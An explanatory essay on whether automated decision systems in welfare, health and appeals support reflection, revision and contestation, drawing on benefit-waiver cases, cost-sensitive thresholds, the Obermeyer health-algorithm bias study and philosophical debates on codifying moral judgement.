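# Reflection, revision and contestation in automated decision systems

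## What moral judgement involves and what automated decision systems do

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines decisions about people, using written rules, a statistical score or a language model. These decisions include who qualifies for a benefit, who may enter a country and which job applicants get an interview. Many of them are partly moral. For example, deciding whether a poor person should repay money that an office paid out by mistake involves fairness as well as law and arithmetic.

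Most people think that a question of fairness calls for thought about the particular case (reflection), a willingness to change one's mind (revision) and a hearing for the person who has to live with the result (contestation). The first question is whether a system that applies one fixed procedure to thousands of cases supports, weakens or removes these activities. The second is whether structured procedures, such as checklists, case meetings or software that only asks questions, can help people deliberate without deciding for them.

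### The three activities

Philosophers use the term "moral judgement" for several different things. *Moral judgement* (Cullity, 2011) distinguishes the activity of thinking about whether something is right or unjust from the state of mind in which that thinking ends, and both from a supposed capacity to go beyond rules. This section concerns the activity, particularly thinking about what one ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes it as explicit thinking in which a person, guided by an assessment of the reasons, tries to reach a well-supported answer.

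Reflection means examining one's own reasons for a judgement, including what they may leave out. For example, a teacher about to refuse a pupil more time for an essay might ask herself whether she is refusing because the excuse is weak or because the pupil annoyed her last week. She might also realise that she knows nothing about the pupil's home life.

Revision means changing a judgement, or the principle or rule behind it, in response to reasons. The philosopher W. D. Ross imagined someone who has promised to meet a friend and can prevent a serious accident only by breaking the promise. Ross assumed that any well brought-up person would prevent the accident. Anyone who had believed that promises always bind must then revise either that principle or their judgement about this case, and will probably loosen the principle. In other cases, a principle that someone has good reason to keep can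 show that a snap judgement was wrong, and the person revises the judgement instead.

Contestation is a challenge to a decision, or to the rule behind it, that the decision-maker must answer. For example, if a driver appeals against a parking ticket because a tree hid the sign, the council must cancel the ticket or explain why it stands. Complaining to a neighbour is not contestation, because the neighbour does not have to answer. A driver who argues that the parking restriction makes no sense on a Sunday is challenging the rule. A system that allows such challenges is contestable.

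People often do all this badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites experiments in which people could give no reasons for their moral intuitions, and others in which the order of the scenarios changed the verdicts, even among professional philosophers. The fair comparison for an automated system is therefore an ordinary official with many cases to process, who may not reflect much either.

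### Open-ended judgement

Judgement is open-ended when nobody can list in advance every consideration that may matter. An American benefits case illustrates this.

Gary Quinlivan was in prison from 1963 to 1985 and received disability benefits there. In 1980 Congress barred such payments to certain imprisoned felons, but he kept receiving them until 1982, and the net overpayment reached $4,601.40. Quinlivan did not know that the law had changed. When an official booklet made him suspect a problem, he wrote at once to the Social Security Administration, which then demanded the money back. He asked the agency to waive the debt.

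The law allows a waiver if the person was not at fault and if recovering the money would either defeat the purpose of the benefit or be "against equity and good conscience". The Social Security Administration's regulation *Against equity and good conscience; defined* limited that last phrase to three groups: people who had changed their position for the worse because of the money or a notice that it would come, people who had given up a valuable right for the same reason, and people who lived in a separate household and never received the money. Financial circumstances did not count. The agency decided that Quinlivan did not qualify.

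In *Quinlivan v. Sullivan* (1990), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit overturned the refusal, giving weight to facts that were not on the list. Quinlivan had left prison with no possessions, transport or income. He could get state assistance only by running down his savings, so he could hardly have set the money aside in case he lost. The agency had also taken five years to make its first decision on his request. The judges held that Congress had intended a broad idea of fairness that "takes into account the facts and circumstances of each case". They added that lack of fault alone is not enough for a waiver, and that decision-makers should apply the standard cautiously.

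Quinlivan had contested both the refusal and the rule, and the agency partly revised the rule. The Social Security Administration's *Acquiescence Ruling 92-5(9)* (1992) told staff to consider all the circumstances, but only for claimants in the nine western states and the Pacific territories where the court's decisions are binding. The agency's current staff instructions, *Against Equity and Good Conscience* (2024), add eight situations in which recovery counts as unfair, including misinformation from an official source and missing paperwork. None of the eight concerns an agency that takes five years to reply. The longer list covers more cases, but a claimant like Quinlivan can still fall outside it.

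By contrast, Australian law lets officials waive a benefit debt in "special circumstances". A tribunal ruled in 1984 that such an expression is "incapable of precise or exhaustive definition", and the Federal Court held in 1991 that nobody can set out a complete list of the relevant factors. Both rulings appear in *Waiver of debt on the basis of special circumstances*, part of the Guides to Social Policy Law, the manual for decision-makers.

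Services Australia's *Special circumstances debt waivers* also gives staff worked examples. In one, a disability pensioner called Alistair takes in a boarder. Three days later he learns he has an incurable disease, crashes his car on the way home from the doctor and spends almost twelve weeks in a coma, leaving the rent unreported. The agency comments that these circumstances are not particularly unusual individually but that their overall effect may be, and it advises waiving the debt. In another example, Dorothy delays reporting a new partner because a burst hose has flooded her home. The agency advises refusing a waiver because she knew she had to report the change. An open-ended standard can therefore still lead to a firm refusal with a stated reason. Philosophers dispute whether sound moral judgement is nonetheless codifiable, meaning that someone could state it fully as rules.

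### Three kinds of system

Canada's directive on automated decision systems applies to those that federal departments have developed or bought since April 2020. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers any software, from fixed rules to generative AI, that replaces or assists human judgement in a decision that affects someone's rights or interests.

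**Written rules.** A program takes entries from a record, such as dates, income and household, checks them against conditions that people wrote beforehand, and produces a decision or an amount. The same entries always give the same result. A program built on the American list would need a yes or no for each listed situation, and would refuse whenever every answer was no. It would refuse Quinlivan instantly each time he applied. Someone must also supply the answers, which can take judgement. Quinlivan argued that spending the money on clothes, a used truck and living expenses had changed his position for the worse. The judges doubted that this fitted the regulation, since he already knew that the agency wanted the money back. The Canadian directive leaves out the simplest rules, such as a minimum age of 18 that a regulation clearly sets, because applying them takes no judgement.

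**Statistical scores.** Statistical scoring starts with past cases and their recorded outcomes. A training program calculates how much weight to give each feature of a case so that the results match those outcomes as closely as possible. The system then uses these weights to combine the features of a new case into a score. The Canadian guide gives the example of estimating the probability that a financial transaction is fraudulent. Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, stress that people have to fix the goal and the categories before the calculation begins, and that the calculation treats the data as plain facts. To turn scores into decisions, someone also has to settle which scores lead to which treatment.

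A language model takes text as input, such as instructions, documents or the transcript of a hearing. The model, trained on a very large body of writing, computes how probable each possible next fragment of text is, given everything before it. The software selects a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The output may be a summary, a recommendation or a complete ruling.

Nevada's employment department bought a system of this third kind from Google to handle appeals over unemployment benefits. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the system uses the hearing records and relevant state law to draft a ruling for the referee who conducts the hearing to sign. Under the contract, the output must be correct nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. This measures agreement with the staff, so it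 would not reveal a blind spot that the staff share. In trials on old appeals, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and failed to draw on all the documents. The department's director said in March 2026 that both faults had been fixed, and a later opinion column, The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, describes the tool as in use.

### Deciding and recommending

Any of these systems can decide alone or advise a person. The Canadian government calls a decision fully automated when the system makes it on its own, and partially automated when the system contributes to it, for example by giving an official a score or a summary, or by deciding one step in the process. The directive covers both, even where an officer makes the final decision. In the Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation*, officials who reviewed the directive complained that the line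 between recommending a decision and making one was unclear and had caused confusion.

The line is blurred in practice too. A reviewer, who can confirm or change what the system proposes, may read the file and make up their own mind, treating the proposal as one opinion among others. But if the reviewer signs whatever arrives, the system has in effect decided. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator, feared that reviewers would drift towards signing without scrutiny: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Psychologists call this danger automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other available information counts against it.

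Nevada's time estimates give some reason to take the worry seriously. Officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes and that human review could add 10 to 30 more. Without the tool, a case takes from 10 minutes to several hours, so a simple appeal could take longer with the tool than without it. The large savings come from complicated appeals, and they depend on a referee being able to check in half an hour a ruling that used to take hours to produce.

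### Why agencies automate

Agencies turn to these systems partly to reduce delays. Nevada had built up a large backlog of appeals during the pandemic. Carl Stanfield, the department's chief information officer, said in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that people could wait months, and that hiring more referees was not a simple solution because they need specialist knowledge of state and federal law. Quinlivan waited five years at an agency where people made the decisions, and that wait was part of what made his treatment unfair.

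Consistency is another reason to automate decisions. Two people with the same facts should get the same answer, but they may not if two tired officials read their files. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* names more "efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable decisions" as an aim. Even the Public Law Project, a British legal charity that worries about how little scrutiny courts give these systems, grants in *Public law litigation in the automated state* that automation has "huge potential" to improve the quality of official decisions.

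Cost also matters, because skilled staff are expensive and software can handle another thousand cases for little more money. The software still costs money to build, and Nevada's tool costs $2.6 million.

Evidence of the benefits is harder to find than statements of hope. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, reported that the department's tool had cut turnaround times by up to 75 per cent and "significantly improved" consistency, but gave no figures for consistency. In March 2026 the department was still testing the tool on old appeals and preparing to introduce it, so the 75 per cent figure presumably came from trials.

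### The write-off example

An invented agency will help to put numbers on these matters. It receives 100,000 requests a year from people who ask it to write off a benefit overpayment, meaning to cancel the debt, because repaying would cause them hardship. These people are the decision subjects, the people about whom the agency decides. A statistical model takes in what the agency's records contain about each of them and gives out an estimate of the probability that cancelling is warranted. The agency has 20 reviewers. (Australian officials use the words differently. For them, to waive a debt is to cancel it and to write it off is to postpone recovery, and hardship alone can justify only the postponement.)

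If the reviewers handled every request themselves, each would face 5,000 a year. Someone who works 220 days of seven and a half hours has 99,000 minutes, or slightly under 20 minutes per request, with no time for telephone calls, meetings or appeals. Nevada expects its referees to need about that long just to check a finished draft. The invented agency cannot give every request careful thought, with or without a model. It has to choose which requests get a person's time, and the obvious way to choose is by the model's estimate. But that estimate can be no better than the definition of "warranted" that someone at the agency has chosen.

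## How a moral question becomes a score and a threshold

The write-off agency starts by asking whether it is fair to make this person repay the money. A statistical model can only estimate something narrower, such as how closely this record resembles past records with a certain outcome. People at the agency have to replace the first question with the second, and they make value judgements throughout.

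### Choices that come before any case

They begin by choosing what to predict, which data scientists call the target variable. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) contrasts spam filtering, where people roughly agree about which messages are spam, with cases where the right target is less obvious. The agency could predict whether repayment would push someone into poverty, or whether an experienced reviewer would cancel the debt. The first target takes account of Gary Quinlivan's lack of money but not the agency's five-year delay in answering him. Whoever picks the target decides which reasons for cancelling a debt count. Senior officials and lawyers ought to make this choice, though they may leave it to the technical team. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that the discussion should begin before anyone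 looks at data and include the main groups with a stake in the system.

Databases don't record whether repayment would be unfair, so the technical team then looks for a measurable stand-in, known as a label or proxy. An employer who wants to identify good employees might use how rarely people are late. But poorer people often live further from work and get stuck in traffic, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* points out, so this label counts against them even if they do the job better. For the write-off agency, the most convenient stand-in is whether reviewers cancelled similar debts in the past, which makes the reviewers' past decisions the standard of fairness. A model trained on American waiver decisions from before Quinlivan's appeal would have learned to refuse people like him.

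The choice of data also involves judgement. The agency's records may list income and household size but not whether the person reported the overpayment as soon as they suspected it. Leaving out a fact treats it as irrelevant or not worth collecting. Often nobody on the project made this choice, because someone designed the forms years earlier for another purpose.

Finally, the agency must set a threshold, the score at which refusals change to grants, and decide what happens on each side of it. A low score could lead to a final refusal, a telephone call or deferral to a person. Managers should decide these consequences before anyone sets the threshold, because a wrong refusal does less harm if the applicant can easily get it corrected.

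### Deriving the threshold

Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gives the standard derivation. Let p be the probability that cancelling the debt is warranted, c_FP the cost of a wrong grant (a false positive), and c_FN the cost of a wrong refusal (a false negative). Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

If the agency grants the request, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it refuses, the expected cost is p × c_FN. Granting is at least as good as refusing when

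(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN.

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN), and therefore

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a wrong refusal and a wrong grant are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong refusal is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

| How bad a wrong refusal is, compared with a wrong grant | Threshold | Decision when p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 0.67 | Refuse |
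| Equally bad | 0.50 | Refuse |
| Twice as bad | 0.33 | Refuse |
| Four times as bad | 0.20 | Grant |
| Nine times as bad | 0.10 | Grant |

Suppose that 1,000 applicants each have an estimated 0.3 probability of deserving to have their debt cancelled, and that the estimates are accurate. Refusing them all wrongs 300 people, while granting all the requests cancels 700 debts that should have stood. If the two errors are equally bad, refusal is better because it does 300 units of harm rather than 700. If a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a wrong cancellation, refusal does 1,200 units of harm and the agency should cancel every debt, even though the applicants and the model are the same.

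Elkan shows that the decision depends only on the relative size of the costs, so doubling both does not change the threshold. The costs need not be financial. It can also be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly block a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Likewise, with a threshold of 0.2, the agency will cancel some debts that it thinks people should probably repay.

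The formula need not assume that correct decisions cost nothing. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a paper on detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, gives the general formula, which replaces the cost of each error with the cost of being wrong minus the cost of being right. Suppose a wrong grant costs 1, a wrong refusal costs 4, and a correct refusal costs 0.5 because collecting money from a poor person takes staff time and causes distress. The threshold then falls from 0.2 to 0.5/4.5, or about 0.11, so someone has to decide whether to count that distress.

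Researchers can sometimes base the costs on measurable harm. In the heartbeat paper, the threshold falls from 0.381 to 0.218 as the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5 to 5.5 per cent. In other cases the ratio is more open to choice. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (2026), a study of which donated kidneys should leave the normal order of allocation, tried seven cost ratios from 0.1 to 9, which correspond to thresholds from 0.91 down to 0.10. Nobody can choose between them by arithmetic, and the write-off agency cannot learn from a medical trial how many wrongly cancelled debts are as bad as one debt wrongly collected from a sick pensioner.

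### Who chooses the ratio

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a method for emergency triage in which clinicians choose how much weight to give each kind of error. They might say that missing an emergency is five times as bad as an unnecessary referral. The method then uses a sample of locally reviewed cases to find the threshold that best carries out this preference. Using these cases to set the threshold also helps when a model's stated probabilities are systematically too high or too low.

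Language models can also learn to notice when nobody has supplied the costs of errors. In an exercise from *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), a model must first state whether the cost of a false alarm, the cost of a miss, or both are missing, and it may decide only when it has both. This is sensible because a probability cannot determine a decision without them.

Ordinary software does not require an agency to choose a threshold. In scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, the default threshold for a yes-or-no prediction is a probability of 0.5. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the library's documentation, warns that this default is "most likely not optimal" for the task at hand. An agency that keeps it treats a wrong refusal and a wrong grant as equally bad, even if nobody there has discussed whether they are.

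Once the threshold is in place, nobody reconsiders the ratio when a single case comes up. An applicant with an estimate of 0.15 might be seriously ill, so that a wrong refusal would be nine times as bad as a wrong grant. The right threshold for her would be 0.1, but the agency uses 0.2 and refuses her. A reviewer who sees only "0.15, below threshold" has no reason to think about the ratio.

The agency could let the costs vary from case to case. Elkan describes card fraud, where the cost of approving a fraudulent payment depends on its size. A write-off formula could similarly include the size of the debt or a record of illness. This would help the woman in the example if the agency had thought to record illness, but not someone whose situation is serious for a reason nobody anticipated.

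### Health-care cost as a measure of medical need

A well-chosen threshold cannot make up for a bad stand-in, as a study of American hospital care showed. Health systems in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to find suitable patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. Becker's Hospital Review, citing The Wall Street Journal, identified the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, in *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*.

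The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical spending for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. Doctors received a prompt to consider enrolling patients above the 55th. Predicting spending seemed reasonable because sicker people cost more on average, insurers record costs well, and the programme was partly meant to save money.

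The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, comparing people with the same score. The scores predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This was because the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. The researchers suggest several causes, including poverty, distrust of medicine and doctors' attitudes.

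To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

A count of diagnosed conditions is also a stand-in for health, and people who rarely see a doctor may have fewer diagnoses. The team therefore had good reason to look at test results too. At the same score, Black patients had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia.

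Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0 per cent for avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7 per cent for active chronic conditions. Changing the label reduced accuracy modestly. The top group chosen by the cost model accounted for 16.5 per cent of all spending, compared with 12.1 per cent for the chronic-conditions model.

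Doctors had some power to correct the scores, but this made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2 per cent. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have made it 18.3 per cent, and the gap between the two figures was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2 per cent.

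An ordinary fairness check could have missed the problem, because the algorithm predicted cost fairly across the groups. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) argues more generally that an algorithm can meet fairness criteria while predicting the wrong quantity, and proposes a test for this.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Checking a label may take less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that identified the least biased of the same kinds of label from a sample of 1,024 patients.

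A US health rule published in the Federal Register (2024) has a section on discrimination in the use of "patient care decision support tools". The section covers both software and paper aids such as triage flowcharts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*. A federal court struck down other provisions of the rule, on gender identity, in October 2025, but a Federal Register notice of June 2026 confirms that the rest remain in force.

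### From the caseworker to the designer

Dutch student grants show how automating an agency affects its officials' discretion, or freedom of judgement. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials once decided whether a student was gifted and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were doing. These officials were "street-level bureaucrats", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion.

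Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step required staff to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, they typed in forms and the computer decided. A person assessed the application only if the student formally objected. Bovens and Zouridis call the final stage a system-level bureaucracy, where staff build and maintain the system but no longer handle individual cases.

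Traffic fines changed in a similar way. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver proved a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, a camera recorded the offence, a computer issued a fixed fine, and the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Software designers and legal staff still had to interpret the law, deciding how to define vague terms and turn them into decision trees. An administrative court rejected their interpretation of the rules on student travel expenses, for example. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, describe the same shift in moral terms, with automation leaving less room for ethical deliberation in particular cases and moving attention to how people design and deploy the system.

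Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers made 77 per cent of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014 and decide about 90 per cent of the country's 11 million annual tax returns. They call the system builders the new street-level bureaucrats, "although they never see an individual case". But they also cite Dutch research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found in 2007 that front-line staff kept some freedom to interpret and choose, and that the technology hid this discretion rather than moving it elsewhere. An official who cannot change the program may still decide how to describe a case when entering it. This leaves room for mercy, but the person affected can hardly challenge a judgement that looks like data entry.

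Designers can look at all of a system's results together, so they can find faults that caseworkers cannot see and correct them for everyone. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how hundreds of American hospitals adopted a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. A later test on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had used it routinely without realising this, because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. The revised label in the health-cost study is a hopeful example of such a correction, although outside researchers had to find the problem first.

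### The case for rules

The old discretion was often unfair. Dutch officials gave women students smaller grants on the assumption that they could sew their own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. Bovens and Zouridis observe that an expert system "will not look out the window". They also cite research on comparable agencies that found the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too much.

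The experiments on moral judgement mentioned earlier are firmer evidence of inconsistency than these stories, which do not measure how often two officials would have disagreed about the same file. In those experiments, changing the order of the scenarios changed people's verdicts. The threshold formula also shows how careful people can disagree. Suppose that two of the agency's reviewers both put the probability for an applicant at 0.3. One thinks that the two errors are equally bad and refuses. The other thinks that a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a wrong cancellation and cancels the debt. The outcome then depends on which reviewer gets the file, and neither may ever have stated their ratio. A single published threshold removes this dependence and gives everyone the same ratio to argue about.

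This is a good argument against letting each official set their own ratio, but a weaker one for removing discretion altogether, because a rule treats cases as alike whenever they match on the information it uses. The hospital algorithm gave the same score to patients with the same predicted spending, though some were much sicker than others. In the write-off example, two people with identical records get the same answer even if one caused the overpayment by lying and the other was in Quinlivan's position. Reviewers who disagree about such a pair may be inconsistent, or one may have noticed something missing from the record.

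Applying a rule consistently can also spread a mistake. An unfair official harms the people on one caseload, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a faulty method of averaging income to hundreds of thousands of people. Bovens and Zouridis accept that applying the law without regard to the circumstances of a case can itself be arbitrary. They propose publishing the decision trees, putting the designers' choices before parliament and adding hardship clauses, which let people raise circumstances that the system does not cover. Publication and parliamentary scrutiny make the designers answer for the rules while keeping decisions consistent. Hardship clauses return some discretion to officials, who may again disagree about who deserves an exception.

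## Arguments that moral judgement cannot be automated, and the replies

A hardship clause allows exceptions because written rules will sometimes give the wrong answer. Some philosophers think no set of moral rules, however carefully drafted, could avoid this. Others argue that a machine would lack something important even if all its answers were right.

### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

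*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) starts from the example of kindness. Being gentle with people's feelings is not enough to make someone kind, because sometimes the important fact is that another person has a right, even though respecting it will upset somebody. A kind person has to see which fact matters most.

McDowell argues that a mature moral outlook is not codifiable, so good moral judgement cannot come from knowing rules and deducing each decision from a general principle and a fact about the case. However subtle the rules are, he thinks there will be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". This can happen even if the people who wrote the rules have not changed their minds, because their view never fitted a formula. McDowell was not writing about computers, but a program of written rules works by this kind of deduction. If he is right, no such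 program can fully reproduce good moral judgement.

McDowell argues that people can be consistent without following a rule, using an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who is learning to add 2 correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists he is still doing the same thing. His earlier answers did not rule this out, and neither did the words "add 2", since he may have understood them differently all along. Other people continue with 1002 because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, relying on it in ethics is not irrational.

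The Social Security Administration's experience fits McDowell's view. Its first list of unfair situations did not cover Gary Quinlivan's, and the longer one could still miss someone like him. But gaps in two lists do not prove that every list must fail. McDowell offers no proof either. He says that codification should seem implausible "to an unprejudiced eye", which will not persuade someone who finds it plausible.

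Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical position called particularism, which denies that moral thought depends on principles at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), his main argument is that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. The fact that a remark would be funny is often a reason to make it, but at a funeral it may be a reason to keep quiet, and in some situations it makes no difference. If all reasons vary in this way, no principle can settle for every case whether a feature counts for or against an act.

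For example, having already spent an overpaid benefit usually counts towards cancelling the debt, because repayment will be harder. But it may count against cancelling if the person knew that the agency wanted the money back, as the judges noted in Quinlivan's case. Suppose the agency scores write-off applications with a formula that adds 0.2 whenever the applicant has spent the money. This fixed weight always favours the applicant, which is the mistake Dancy describes. The designers can correct it by subtracting 0.5 when the applicant both spent the money and knew about the overpayment. Spending the money then adds 0.2 for applicants who did not know and subtracts 0.3 for those who did.

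Philosophers who defend principles, known as generalists, can make the same move in words by saying that spending the money counts towards cancellation unless the person knew it was an overpayment. Dancy's observation therefore does not rule out principles, or calculation, as long as someone can state what makes the difference. Particularists will answer that the exceptions have exceptions too, as when the person knew about the overpayment but spent the money on urgent medicine. The two sides disagree about whether the list of exceptions ever ends, and a few examples cannot settle that. Particularists also appeal to history. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, brilliant philosophers have searched for principles throughout the history of the subject without reaching wide agreement on any. This lack of agreement is weak evidence that no true principles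 exist, since people also disagree about questions that have answers, but it is a more serious problem for an agency, which has to put somebody's principles into its software.

Generalists also make the practical argument that people need to know what to expect from one another, and shared principles seem an easy way to achieve this. Dancy replies, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ethics without Principles*, that most people can be trusted to act rightly without principles to tell them how. This may be true among friends, but it is less reassuring for an applicant whose file could go to any of 20 reviewers, who may weigh the same facts differently. The applicant also needs to know the agency's reasons beforehand to prepare a case or dispute the rule.

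Even if the generalists are completely right, the agency might not be able to turn their principles into a program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes principles that explain why acts are right from principles that people can use to decide. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market, but an investor cannot use it to decide what to buy today. Similarly, "do not recover money when recovery would be unfair" may be true, but a programmer cannot turn it into code without first deciding what is unfair. The entry adds that a principle can be a useful guide even if applying it takes judgement.

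The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a related difficulty in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this the open texture of rules. He thought it was unavoidable, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they would want in the cases they did not foresee. An official who meets such a case has to make a choice that the rule does not settle.

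Hart's argument allows for plenty of automation, because he thought that rules settle most ordinary cases. An agency could let software handle the clear cases and send the rest to people. McDowell's argument is more troubling for such an agency because it concerns rules that give a clear but wrong answer, whereas Hart's official knows when the rule doesn't settle the case. An ambulance is obviously a vehicle, and Quinlivan obviously fell outside the three groups. A program that passed only unclear cases to a person would therefore have decided Quinlivan's case itself.

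### Whether examples can replace rules

These arguments concern rules that people write down, but many modern systems learn from examples instead. McDowell's own account of moral education might seem to favour such systems. He observes that pupils who are shown what to do in a few instances, with some talk about why, can then handle new cases. Perhaps a neural network, a program that adjusts many internal weights until its outputs fit its examples, could do the same. Dancy himself suggested in 1999 that such networks might offer a model of moral learning. In 2006 Marcello Guarini trained one on the moral intuitions of 60 college students, and it extended them to new cases with some accuracy.

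Graff (2024) rejects this reply. He argues that good moral decisions depend on moral sensitivity, the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter and how. Like McDowell, he holds that any finite set of examples fits many different patterns. People mostly settle on the same pattern because they share a biology and an upbringing. They can imagine being the person who gets hurt, and they understand a reproachful tone of voice. A network lacks this background, so it may learn a different pattern from the same examples.

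He imagines a care robot that looks after a forgetful patient who must not eat gluten. From its training examples, the robot learns to step in whenever the patient tries to buy bread. Then gluten-free bread comes on the market. A human carer would understand that the point was to avoid gluten, but the robot has only learned to react to things that look like bread, so it stops the patient from buying a harmless loaf. Researchers found a similar problem in image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon.

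Graff thinks larger training sets would help less with ethics than with images. A photograph contains everything needed to classify it, but a moral situation may depend on years of shared memories between two people. Society also changes, so new cases keep falling outside the range of the old ones. When a person makes a moral mistake, others can explain the mistake and judge from the response whether the person has understood. According to Graff, engineers can only give a network more examples and hope that it generalizes correctly.

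Graff's account of training is out of date for language models. He describes networks that learn from labels such as "this act is wrong", without explanations. Language models learn from vast amounts of text in which people explain, excuse and criticise what they and others have done. A carer can tell a language model that the problem is gluten, ask what that means for a gluten-free loaf, and dispute its answer. Only tests can show how far this ability extends to unfamiliar moral cases, and Graff does not rule such tests out. He accepts that a machine could in principle do the right thing at least as often as a good person, but objects that we could not know this in advance.

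The objection remains strong against statistical scores like the write-off agency's, because they cannot take account of facts that were never recorded. The agency's model can learn that illness matters more when the debt is large, even if nobody wrote that rule, because both facts are in the records. But if no column records the agency's own five-year delay, the model cannot learn that the delay matters, and more examples with the same gap would not help. A language model that reads the applicant's letter could take the delay into account, provided that the applicant mentions it and the system's instructions allow it.

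Graff does not oppose all automation. He thinks it suits public decisions in which officials should ignore personal relationships and have no individual discretion. His example is disaster triage, where hospitals already use checklists and decision trees to allocate scarce treatment. He contrasts this with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud between 2004 and 2019, mostly over innocent administrative errors. Several politicians and journalists partly blamed officials' lack of freedom to look at individual cases. Cancelling a benefit debt is also a public decision, but Graff thinks officials need discretion for tasks like telling an honest mistake from a dishonest one.

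### Advice that nobody stands behind

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that a machine could give the same advice as a panel of experts and still be unable to do what a good adviser does. He imagines Adam, whose father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. If they stop, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he often put his own family first. Adam loves his father and does not know what to do. He downloads an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of professional ethicists, follows its recommendation and sleeps well.

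Most readers will feel that Adam has gone wrong. Sparrow compares him with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a good mechanic decide how to repair his car. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow, since it makes no difference which competent person does the sum or diagnoses the engine. Adam's decision is his own in a way that theirs are not. If he later feels remorse, it will be for what he did, and he cannot pass it on to the app.

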